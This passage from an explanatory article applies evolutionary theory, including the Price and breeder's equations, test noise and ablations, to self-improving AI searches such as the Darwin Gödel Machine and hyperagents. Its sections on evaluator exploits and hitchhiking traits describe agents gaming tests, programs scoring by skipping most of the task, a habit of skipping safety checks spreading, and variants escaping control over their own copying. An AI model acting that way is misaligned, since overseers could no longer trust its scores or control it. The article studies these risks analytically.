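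A record that leaves out rejected copies can make the language model that writes the changes look better than it is. Suppose the model makes two altered copies of a program that scores 0.30. One scores 0.35 and the other 0.25, and the database admits only the better one. An analyst who counts only the admitted copy will find a transmission gain of 0.05, although the model's changes did not raise the score on average. Counting both copies makes the transmission term zero and attributes the gain to selection at admission.

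When every copy is counted, the two terms correspond to two parts of the software. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the first term to monitor the selection procedure and the second to monitor the operators that create new candidates. The second term can be large when one language model makes all the changes. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* describes how people may keep editing a text in the same direction because of their own preferences, without selection. Similarly, a model that tends to add checks and comments would lengthen the code in every lineage.

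### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a shorter formula, R = h²S. The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole population's average. The response R is how far the offspring's average exceeds that same population average. The heritability h² is the ratio R/S. If a population averages 0.30, the chosen parents average 0.40 and h² is 0.5, the offspring should average 0.35. The formula requires stronger assumptions than the Price equation. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that it relies heavily on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' inherited values, which nobody can observe directly.

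Narrow-sense heritability covers only genetic effects that add up independently, since sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. Broad-sense heritability covers all inherited differences, and *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* uses it for asexual populations. The broad version also suits forked software better, because a child begins with its parent's entire code. Both versions describe one trait in one population at one time, so a single agent does not have a heritability.

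For the three agents above, S and R are both 0.033, so the breeder's equation gives an h² of 1, which would mean perfect inheritance, even though the best agent's child scored a fifth lower than its parent. Of the two agents that reproduced, one scored 0.20 higher than the other, but its child scored only 0.05 higher than the other's children, a slope of 0.25. If the same line held for the childless agent, its children would have scored 0.325. Had all three agents reproduced equally, the average child would then have scored 0.358, which is 0.025 above the parents' average. On this reading, the choice of parents added only 0.008 of the total gain of 0.033, and the changes to the copies added the rest.

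The ambiguity is real, even though two points are too few for a serious line fit. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the Price equation that pairs w with the children's trait instead of the parent's. This version gives the second split, but it needs a trait value for the children the childless parent never had. For software, a researcher can supply that value by forking the agent and testing the copies.

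Breeders solve a similar problem with a control population. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a study of the small plant *Arabidopsis*, measured R as the difference between the selected plants and the controls, then estimated heritability from ten generations of selection. In software, the control is a second search in which the same model writes the changes but the parents are chosen at random. Any gain in this control run cannot come from selecting parents by score.

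Both equations cover one generation. A parent can also matter through descendants that appear much later, and a measure called clade metaproductivity is meant to capture this effect.

### How noisy tests hide inheritance

Suppose an agent's true score, meaning the share of tasks it would solve over an unlimited number of attempts, is 0.4. If it attempts 60 tasks and each is an independent trial, its measured score has a standard error of

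√(0.4 × 0.6/60) ≈ 0.063,

or nearly four tasks. Suppose also that true scores in the archive differ by a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of true scores is then 0.0025, and the noise adds a variance of 0.0040. Only 0.0025/0.0065, or 38.5%, of the variance in measured scores is real.

Test noise limits how heritable a score can appear. Even if every child were an exact copy of its parent, the slope of the children's measured scores against their parents' would be only about 0.385. If an agent measures 0.50 in an archive that averages 0.40, its true score is probably nearer 0.44, so perfect copies would seem to have lost six percentage points. A weak correlation between parents' and children's scores is therefore poor evidence of weak inheritance unless the analyst knows how noisy the test was.

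Longer tests raise the share of variance that reflects real differences between agents, which would be 68% on 200 tasks but only 9% on ten. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives the same advice for crops, where better trials and more replication raise h². But on a fixed budget, more replication means breeders can test fewer candidates. With 6,000 task attempts and the figures above, picking the best of 30 agents tested on 200 tasks each would yield a true advantage of about 0.084 over the average. The advantage would be about 0.078 with 100 agents tested on 60 tasks each, and only about 0.05 with 600 agents tested on ten tasks each.

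These calculations assume that each agent gets its own random draw of tasks. If all agents attempt the same 60, their scores are less noisy because they all face the same easy and hard tasks. An agent that always solves the same 24 tasks and always fails the other 36 has no noise in its score. But a fixed set also rewards agents that happen to suit those tasks. Copies inherit that advantage, so it counts as heritable, but it may disappear on a different set of tasks.

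### The shared-environment problem

Young birds from one nest resemble one another partly because they share genes and partly because the same parents feed them. For software relatives, the shared environment is the base model, and it can mislead an analyst who pools several runs. Suppose one run uses a weak model and averages a score of 0.3, while another uses a strong model and averages 0.5. Scores within each run have a standard deviation of 0.05, and children inherit none of that variation. The correlation between parents' and children's scores in the pooled data would still be 0.8, because each child runs on the same model as its parent.

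Even within one run, measuring inheritance requires comparing parent-child pairs with unrelated pairs, because agents that share a model can resemble each other without being related. If a child solves 80% of the tasks that its parent solved, but two unrelated agents overlap by 75%, most of the resemblance between parent and child comes from the shared model.

Biologists separate the effects of genes and upbringing by cross-fostering, in which they move eggs or newborns to another family. Researchers can do the same with agents by keeping the code and replacing the base model. Suppose two agents score 0.30 and 0.45 on one model and 0.50 and 0.65 on another. The second model adds 0.20 to both scores, and the remaining gap of 0.15 comes from the code. If both agents instead scored 0.50 on the second model, the better agent's advantage depended on the first model, perhaps because its code made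 up for one of that model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tried such swaps with their best agent, and it still outperformed the original agent.

A self-editing agent may use one model to solve the test problems and another to change its code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot runs. Replacing only the problem-solving model shows whether the agent's skill at the tasks carries over to another model, while replacing only the code-editing model shows whether its ability to improve its own code does.

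### Is this Darwinian evolution?

Scholars disagree about whether searches like these are Darwinian. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but also about whether knowledge of natural evolution helps predict what such systems will become.

The case for calling engineered populations Darwinian starts from Lewontin's conditions, which do not restrict where the variation comes from or who does the selecting. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept this point in *The Selfish Machine?*, though they resist alarming conclusions from evolutionary theory. They also note that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, then turned to people who alter a breed without meaning to, and then to nature.

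In *Evolvable AI*, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Every search described so far is a breeder scenario. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of their argument, gives the inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design as reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms. On this view, a process with directed variation still counts as evolution, and the directed variation makes it more powerful.

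Boudry and Friederich answer that meeting the minimum conditions tells us little. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations along several scales. In a paradigm case, copying is accurate but imperfect, variation is plentiful, small changes usually have small effects, and success depends on an individual's own features. Marginal cases meet the minimum conditions but lack some of these properties. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is marginal because engineers make large, planned changes and borrow so many ideas across lineages that ancestry no longer forms a clear tree. Their most important reason is that intelligent agents direct the variation and, above all, the selection.

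By these standards, population-based training is the closest of the four systems to a paradigm case. It copies weights exactly, changes settings at random and overwrites the weaker networks, although the networks also learn between rounds of copying. Promptbreeder copies much less faithfully, and AlphaEvolve borrows from programs other than the parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine copies code exactly, but all its changes are planned, and its main run attempted only 80 copies. Its agents never die, but they still have the reproductive competition that *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats as a core attribute, because every agent that joins the archive lowers the others' chances of becoming a parent.

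The oldest objection concerns whether variation is blind. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. More than half a century later, Simonton (2013) complained in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that the dispute over this theory remained unresolved, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "blind". Simonton describes each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and how much its creator already knows about that usefulness, which makes blindness a matter of degree. A language model's proposals for a better file editor clearly draw on information about what makes editors useful. But nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts on SWE-bench produced agents that could not edit code, so its ability to predict which changes would work was limited.

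Gabora (2013) makes a different objection to Campbell's theory. Each sketch an artist draws changes the artist's standard for judging the next, so the sketches do not form a generation from which anyone could select. The objection is weaker against a search with a fixed benchmark, because every variant gets the same test. It applies more strongly to the part of AlphaEvolve that writes new programs, since the model reads earlier programs before it writes another.

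The dispute bears on whether selection will produce traits that people don't want. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to domesticated animals. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient because people bred from the dogs they liked, so even fierce competition need not favor selfishness. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry extends the comparison to searches over prompts and models, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction.

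Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, counter that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Evaluators will have only behavior by which to judge complex systems, which limits how well they can test for rare disasters. According to the HUN-REN account, traditional breeders also selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas selecting AI for cognitive ability may erode control. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI may become so opaque that we can judge it only by its behavior, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for millennia.

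Domestication is the better description of the searches covered here, since people set the test and the rules. But a dog breeder lives with the dog and can notice a bad temper, whereas an automated search chooses which variants to copy by their scores, often without anyone looking at the variants themselves. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects, unintentionally, for any traits that go with it. The theory gives little reason to expect such agents to become selfish or domineering, but it does predict more modest side effects.

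### Exploits of the evaluator

Gardner writes the covariance as the slope of w against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. An exploit that raises the score will usually have a positive slope, but its variance is zero until some variant has it, so selection cannot act on it before then. Exploits should therefore appear suddenly, and more often in longer searches, because each new variant is another chance to find one.

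Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modeled selection by an evaluator with the wrong target. An agent's behavior in their model is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions. In each generation the agent produces several variants, keeps the one closest to the evaluator's target, and then moves closer to the target by learning. If the target is wrong, the agent settles on the wrong behavior, and it does so sooner when it produces more variants.

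Performance can improve before it deteriorates. Suppose the agent starts at 0.4, the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.7. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the true loss (in expected growth) starts at 0.081, falls towards zero as the agent approaches 0.6, and then rises to 0.023 at 0.7, while the measured results improve throughout. In the full model, a separate lineage that already behaves correctly eventually outgrows the rest, because reproduction depends on real outcomes. A search that chooses parents only by benchmark lacks this correction.

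If a gain comes from an exploit, closing the loophole should remove the gain, and the same exploit should appear in independent runs that share the faulty evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, perfect scorers never become parents, so an exploit that solved the entire benchmark could not spread to children. The search could still report the agent that found it as the best one.

### Hitchhiking traits

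Suppose that only the middle agent in the earlier example skips a safety check, and that its children copy the habit. The share of agents with the habit rises from one in three among the parents to two in three among the children. The selection term for skipping the check is +0.33, even if the habit had no effect on the agent's score or its number of children, because the equation measures only association.

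Hitchhiking should be common where the search copies whole programs or networks, and less common where a model rewrites everything, as in many of Promptbreeder's operators. Even a harmful trait can spread this way if it lowers the score by less than its companions raise it. Independent runs help to tell hitchhiking from an exploit: a hitchhiking trait should spread in only some runs, while an exploit should spread wherever it appears. A habit that spreads in every run without raising the score may come from the language model that writes the changes, in which case it will appear in the transmission term.

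### Lucky scores

When a search chooses parents by measured score, it selects for luck as well as ability, so the children of top-scoring agents should, on average, score lower than their parents' measured scores suggest. The effect can be large. If 42 identical agents with a true score of 0.4 each attempted 60 independent tasks, the highest measured score would average about 0.54.

Luck can also favor inconsistency, an unwanted trait. An agent that always solves the same 24 of 60 tasks has the same true score as one with a 40% chance of solving each task, but the erratic agent will solve at least 29 tasks about 12% of the time and the steady one never will. A search that breeds from the highest single result therefore favors erratic agents. The bias lasts longest in archives that never repeat a test. Promptbreeder limits it by drawing new questions for each contest, so a prompt that won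 by luck is soon tested again.

### Traits favored by the rules of admission and parent choice

Some traits raise reproductive success without raising the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's admission test favors agents that edit themselves cautiously, FunSearch's choice of parents favors short code, and the grid in MAP-Elites can protect programs of unusual length. Such traits should differ between systems with different selection rules, even when the benchmark is the same.

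Müller and colleagues expect a more serious version of this problem. According to the HUN-REN account, they warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This would require variants that can influence their own copying in ways their designers did not intend. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that chooses parents sits outside the files that agents edit. This makes such influence harder, but an agent could still game the admission test.

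To detect these traits, an analyst can regress the number of retained children on both the score and the trait, a technique Gardner describes for separating influences on reproduction. If the trait still predicts more children among agents with equal scores and equal time in the archive, the rules are probably the reason.

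## Controlled experiments: what happens when inheritance, the archive or self-modification is removed

An ablation is a controlled experiment that reruns a search with one part removed. If the two searches differ in nothing else, it can separate causes that can't be told apart from a record of parents and scores. In practice, they often differ in other ways, since a search without an archive, for example, also has to choose its parents differently.

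In an early controlled experiment on population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues compared copying only the weights, only the settings, and both. Copying the weights alone brought some of the benefit, but copying both worked best. Fernando and colleagues later removed Promptbreeder's operators one at a time and found that most removals lowered the scores. The operators that generate new prompts therefore mattered, but the test did not show how much a prompt's performance depended on what it inherited from its parent.

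Novikov and colleagues came closer to testing inheritance itself. In one version of AlphaEvolve, they gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of a program from the database. This version did worse than the full system on both test problems, one of which was the search for faster matrix multiplication. But it also lacked the choice of parents and the inspirations from other programs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance.

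### The Darwin Gödel Machine with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with three reduced versions. The original agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot subset, and the searches ended with these best scores:

| Version | Who edits the copy | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Any agent, with better chances for high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
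| Always the best parent | The parent | The agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | The original agent | As in the full system | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These percentages are useful only for comparison with each other, because by the end of 2025 the best models fixed about 80% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used.

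All four versions copy a parent's code before changing it, so none of them tests what happens without inheritance. In the version without an archive, which comes closest to removing selection, any new agent that can still edit code replaces its parent, whatever its score. This search gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, so inheriting changes helped little when the search did not also select which agents to inherit from.

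Always choosing the best agent as the parent added about 16 points on both benchmarks. Letting weaker agents become parents too added another 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. This second gain is the best evidence for keeping an archive of mediocre variants. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent twice included a child that scored below its parent, and a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

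The fixed-modifier experiment removes self-modification. Children still inherit their parents' code, but the original agent makes every change with its whole-file editor. Scores rose early and then levelled off. Only 32.5% of attempts produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The evolved agents had apparently passed on better ways of editing. However, much of the difference may come from the original agent's editor alone, which becomes riskier to use as files grow longer. A fixed modifier with a decent editor might have performed as well as the full system, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

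The experiment is also small. Each version got the same number of attempts, but the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without self-modification and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. For the price of one full run, the researchers could have run either of the cheaper versions twice and kept the better result.

Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gaps of 8 to 10 points are probably real if the reduced versions vary as little from run to run, but that variation is unknown, and 8 points on 50 tasks is four tasks. The 27-point gap between the full system and the version without an archive is much harder to attribute to chance.

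### Editing the survivor or starting over

A cleaner test of inheritance varies only which text the language model edits. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports such a test on prompts and short Python functions. In each round, an evaluator tries the current candidate on 16 to 36 examples, and a language model reads some of the results and writes a new version. In one arm, the model edits the best version found so far. In the other, it edits the original every time, and the search keeps the best result.

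Both arms therefore select among variants, but only the first lets a selected variant reproduce, so by Godfrey-Smith's standard only the first can evolve. The lineages were short, because a search over prompts could test at most seven new versions and a search over programs at most eleven.

The main result rests on 560 of the study's 1,750 runs, with ten runs for each combination of seven tasks, four ways of showing feedback and two arms. The model was GPT-4.1 mini. On examples the search had not used, editing the survivor raised average accuracy from 0.671 to 0.909, a gain of 0.238. The 95% interval for the gain on these seven tasks is 0.224 to 0.252. It widens to 0.104 to 0.363 if the tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks.

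A ticket-routing task shows where the gain comes from. The prompt must make a model send each customer ticket to one of six queues, but the original prompt does not name the queues. The model learns the names only from the answers to tickets it got wrong. When it restarted from the original prompt each round and saw the first four failures, they were always the same four, and accuracy stayed at 0.500. When it edited the surviving prompt instead, accuracy reached 0.925.

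Yang and Shi point out that editing the survivor combines three mechanisms:

- *Inherited text.* A queue name that the model wrote into the prompt in one round is still there in the next.
- *New feedback.* Solved tickets drop out of the list of failures, so the model sees others. On the five tasks with room for improvement, lineages that began with the first four failures went on to meet 46% to 86% of the examples, while restarts met only 17% to 25%.
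- *Smaller steps.* The model can fix a few kinds of error per round and never has to write a complete solution at once.

Only inherited text is heredity in the usual sense. To see how much the feedback mattered, Yang and Shi gave the model that restarted from the original a summary of all failures, with the correct answers, in every round. Its average accuracy rose from 0.633 to 0.789, about half of the way to the 0.946 reached by a model that edited the survivor and saw only four failures at a time. The cause of the remaining difference is less clear, because the summary reduced all the failures to a few patterns. Fully separating the effects of inheritance and feedback would require a model that restarts from the original but sees every failure that a lineage has met.

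A follow-up on Banking77, a public set of questions from bank customers, shows what the prompts inherited. The prompt had to sort questions into 12 categories that the original prompt did not name. Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the model to copy into the prompt every fact revealed by the feedback. Restarting searches then ended with exactly four category names in all ten runs and an accuracy of 0.317. Searches that edited the survivor collected 11.7 names on average and reached 0.856. Without the added sentence, the searches that edited the survivor had reached only 0.372, because the model often failed to write what it had learned into the prompt, so later variants could not inherit it.

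The overall pattern changed little when the model was changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 0.222 from inheritance on the five tasks with room for improvement. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the writer did not clearly help on three of the prompt tasks, but editing the survivor still added 0.380 on those tasks.

The benefit of inheritance depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Yang and Shi deliberately left rules or names out of most of the starting prompts and programs, and they acknowledge that this favors methods that accumulate knowledge over several rounds. On the two of seven tasks where the model already did well without feedback, inheritance changed accuracy by −0.002 and +0.010. On two public benchmarks, the average gain was 0.088, nearly all of it from Banking77. The other benchmark involves identifying the type of error in a translation, and its starting prompt already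 listed every possible answer. Inheritance added 0.017 there, and the instruction to copy facts lowered accuracy by 0.061.

### When fresh attempts do as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler procedures. Independent sampling asks a language model for a program many times and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling also shows the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors, so it passes on earlier work without favoring programs with high scores.

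One experiment compared two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve. On nine mathematical problems, where each method had a budget of $20, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten difficult optimization problems from programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

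Machine-learning competitions gave a different result. The evolutionary system was AIDE, which was built for such contests, and each method had 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE in six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two. Building on earlier programs helped here, even though sequential sampling chose them at random.

The experiment closest to evolving agents used each method to design scaffolds that help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, solve problems from a mathematics competition. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single test. All of these scaffolds scored lower than during the search, because each method had partly selected for lucky scores. Inheritance has little chance to help if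 the scores don't show which parent is better.

These comparisons show how much of a result can come from what all variants share. On one of the mathematical problems, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search could cover a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than the choice of parents had made. The comparisons don't prove that selection and archives are useless, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem and differs from the simple methods in many ways at once. For example, it often edits parts of a file, while the simple methods write a whole one.

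Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs when the prompt included its usual expert advice on packing circles into a square, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If an evolutionary system receives such advice and the baseline does not, gains from the advice would be wrongly attributed to evolution.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept these conditions equal. Their comparison is close to Yang and Shi's but uses thousands of attempts instead of a handful. One method always edits the original program, and the other, called Hill Sampling, edits the best program so far. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. Hill Sampling also found the best single result on a problem by Paul Erdős about the overlap between a function and its complement, although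 always editing the original did well on average.

On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, inheritance had no significant effect. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets can contain numbers in the millions. All methods stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A run with a different model, no starting program and a description of the shape of good solutions reached 99%. A lineage that starts from a poor idea can keep refining it for thousands of attempts.

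Beck and colleagues also tried to improve on keeping a single survivor. They kept several of the best programs, added random or dissimilar ones, and divided the population into 64 groups. None of these changes significantly improved the score on the Erdős problem, and most of the additions lowered it. The result seems to conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where letting weaker agents become parents added 8 to 10 points. But each setting had only three runs. The Erdős problem also needed the fewest rounds of improvement of the three problems, so an archive of stepping stones had little opportunity to help.

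### How budget and task decide the result

A fixed number of attempts can go into one long lineage or many short ones. A long lineage has more time to accumulate improvements, while many short ones offer more chances of a good start. Oved, Pony and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), using three evolutionary systems on five tasks. They ran each system on each task 40 times for 200 rounds and calculated the expected best score for every number of runs and rounds.

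The best way to divide a budget between the number of runs and their length varied widely. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling the work of language models, the system EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. On another scheduling task, a third system, AdaEvolve, stopped benefiting from longer runs after 40 rounds.

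The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task of sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. A comparison based on single runs, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's on SWE-bench, can therefore be wrong about which system is best.

*Evolution or Illusion?* includes independent sampling only as a reference line, so it does not establish that resampling matches evolution, although it has sometimes been read that way. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly a month later. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a search costs. An evolutionary system shows the model a parent and often other programs from the archive, so each attempt used 16,000 to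 39,000 tokens. Independent sampling shows the model only the task description, and each attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. It can therefore make nearly six times as many attempts for the same money.

When evolution and sampling had the same number of tokens, the evolutionary systems led by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues had found a similar result on it, with sequential sampling scoring 0.0365 and independent sampling 0.0334.

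Correcting for tokens reduced evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%, a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. Excluding programs that had earned their scores by skipping most of the task made a much larger difference. Removing one such program cut AdaEvolve's apparent advantage on transaction scheduling from fivefold to 2%.

The comparison also stopped early, because Oved and colleagues had collected only enough independent samples to match about a fifth of the tokens in the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, while the last doubling of the number of samples had not raised the sampling score on circle packing and had raised it by 3.6% on Cloudcast. Evolution's lead would probably have grown with larger budgets.

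A simple model shows why the task matters so much. Suppose a good program needs four improvements, and each new program has a one-in-ten chance of containing each of them. About one in 10,000 fresh attempts contains all four. A search that finds the improvements one at a time, and never loses any, needs about 40 edits. Even if each edit takes as much compute as six fresh attempts, the search takes as much as 240 fresh attempts.

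If the program needs only one improvement, both methods take about ten tries, and inheritance is six times as expensive. Heilbronn seems to need many successive improvements, since Oved and colleagues describe it as a task on which editing a good program keeps improving it. On their other four tasks, the model could write an almost equally good program from scratch.

The model assumes that children keep everything their parents had, but real edits often lose some of it. In the Yang and Shi experiments, children solved 70% to 95% of the examples that their parents had solved, depending on the task. If an edit preserved each of the four improvements with a probability of 0.7, a parent with three of them would pass on all three about a third of the time. A search can discard the damaged children, but it then needs more attempts and loses part of its advantage over fresh sampling.

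### When the modifying procedure is heritable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent edits its own code, but a separate model with a fixed prompt selects what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the mechanism that selects changes part of what each variant inherits. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which reads earlier results and rewrites the program, including its own code. The tests and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

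One experiment optimized the same agents for two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing rewards that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. Each version had five runs of 100 rounds. These are the median scores of the best agents on separate test tasks:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
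| Original meta agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The original agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, and many runs of the reduced versions never fixed this. Part of the full system's gain therefore came from learning to submit an answer correctly. On both tasks, the full system's leads over the two reduced versions were statistically significant, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which had also solved the format problem, was not.

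The most informative experiment resembles cross-fostering. The researchers took one successful hyperagent from each of the five runs and tested it on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the meta agent, the task agent, both or neither, and used the original version of any agent they did not transfer. The meta agent then had 50 rounds to improve the task agent but could not change itself.

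The median improvement was 0.630 when both the meta agent and the task agent were transferred, 0.620 with the meta agent alone, 0.100 with the task agent alone, and zero with the original pair. Most of what these lineages had acquired and could pass on to a new job was a better way of making changes. For example, the evolved meta agents had begun to record which changes had raised scores and what had gone wrong. In one note, an agent warned that the latest revision had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything.

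Agents inherit these notes as well as the code. The meta agent can also read results from the whole archive, so a child may benefit from agents that are not its ancestors. A family tree would not show this influence, or that of AlphaEvolve's inspirations.

Scores on mathematics grading also started at zero because of the answer format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. The transfer test may therefore partly measure whether a meta agent can find and repair a basic fault, which is useful but narrower than the ability to improve an agent that already works.

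A longer experiment allowed the meta agents to keep evolving. After 200 rounds, searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began with the original, but the difference was not significant. The inherited meta agent gave a large head start, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues also say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

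### The effect of inheritance and the size of heritability

An ablation can show that a search does better when variants inherit from one another, but it cannot by itself measure heritability. Suppose three identical agents each score 0.30, and every edit by a language model adds 0.05. After seven rounds, their descendants score 0.65. If the model edited the original agents each time instead, no variant would score above 0.35. Inheritance therefore adds 0.30, but the choice of parent contributes nothing because the parents in each round are identical.

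Conversely, an ablation can find no benefit from inheritance even when heritability is high. Children may resemble their parents almost perfectly while fresh attempts reach the same maximum with fewer resources. The small leads on four of Oved and colleagues' five tasks are compatible with this, so they are weak evidence that offspring failed to inherit their parents' strengths.

Comparing a normal search with the random-parent control described earlier would show how much selection adds. Selection can add a lot only if better parents tend to have better children. A third search could use the same model, feedback and budget but always edit the original agent. Comparing it with the random-parent control would show how far edits build on one another without selection by score.

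Existing experiments test parts of this design. Sequential sampling uses random parents and competes well with ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that edits to mathematical programs can build up without much selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive also edits unselected parents, but it hardly improved. This may be because a flawed agent is also worse at editing the next agent, while a flawed circle-packing program is still a usable draft.

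The hyperagent transfer experiment comes closest to measuring what a lineage passes on, because it pairs meta agents and task agents independently. But the researchers transferred only hyperagents whose descendants had improved strongly. Transferring a random sample, including mediocre ones, would show whether meta agents that did better on their original task also do better on the new one.

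## Lineage records: whether good parents have good descendants

A search that chooses parents by score assumes that good parents tend to have good descendants. Researchers can check this from the search's own log, which already records every retained variant with its parent and score. The log includes mediocre variants, whereas the hyperagent transfer experiment used only successful lineages. But it covers only one run under one set of rules, and those rules gave some variants far more chances to reproduce than others.

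### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ignores how good an agent's descendants are when it chooses parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this can mislead the search, because a high-scoring agent's descendants may never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants may overtake it. Their system, HGM, also evolves agents that rewrite their own code, but it chooses each parent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

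The quantity that HGM tries to estimate is called clade metaproductivity, or CMP. Suppose the search has built a tree of agents T, modifies agent a next, and then continues under its usual policy π until the budget runs out. If U(a′) is the true success rate of an agent a′, then

CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)],

where the maximum covers every agent in a's clade at the end of the search and E averages over the ways the search could unfold. This form assumes that the search can recognize its best agent. CMP depends on the policy as well as the agent, because a line that the search neglects has little chance to produce anything good.

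HGM estimates CMP from the tests it has already run:

estimated CMP = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade.

The definition is based on the best agent in the clade, but the estimate is an average. HGM narrows this gap by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

DGM tests each new agent on a block of tasks. HGM runs one task at a time, then decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the tree holds about 55 agents, averaging 15 tests each.

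HGM picks each parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of uncertain value. It draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + passed), τ(1 + failed)), where the counts are the test results of the agent's clade, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution runs from 0 to 1, centers near the clade's pass rate and narrows as tests accumulate, so an agent whose clade has few tests sometimes draws a high number. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choice less random towards the end. HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses the agent's own results instead of its clade's.

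### A small clade worked by hand

Suppose agent A has two children, A1 and A2, while agent B has one child, B1, and one grandchild, B2:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Own score | Clade's tests passed | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 10 of 30 | 0.33 |
| A1 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 36 of 70 | 0.51 |
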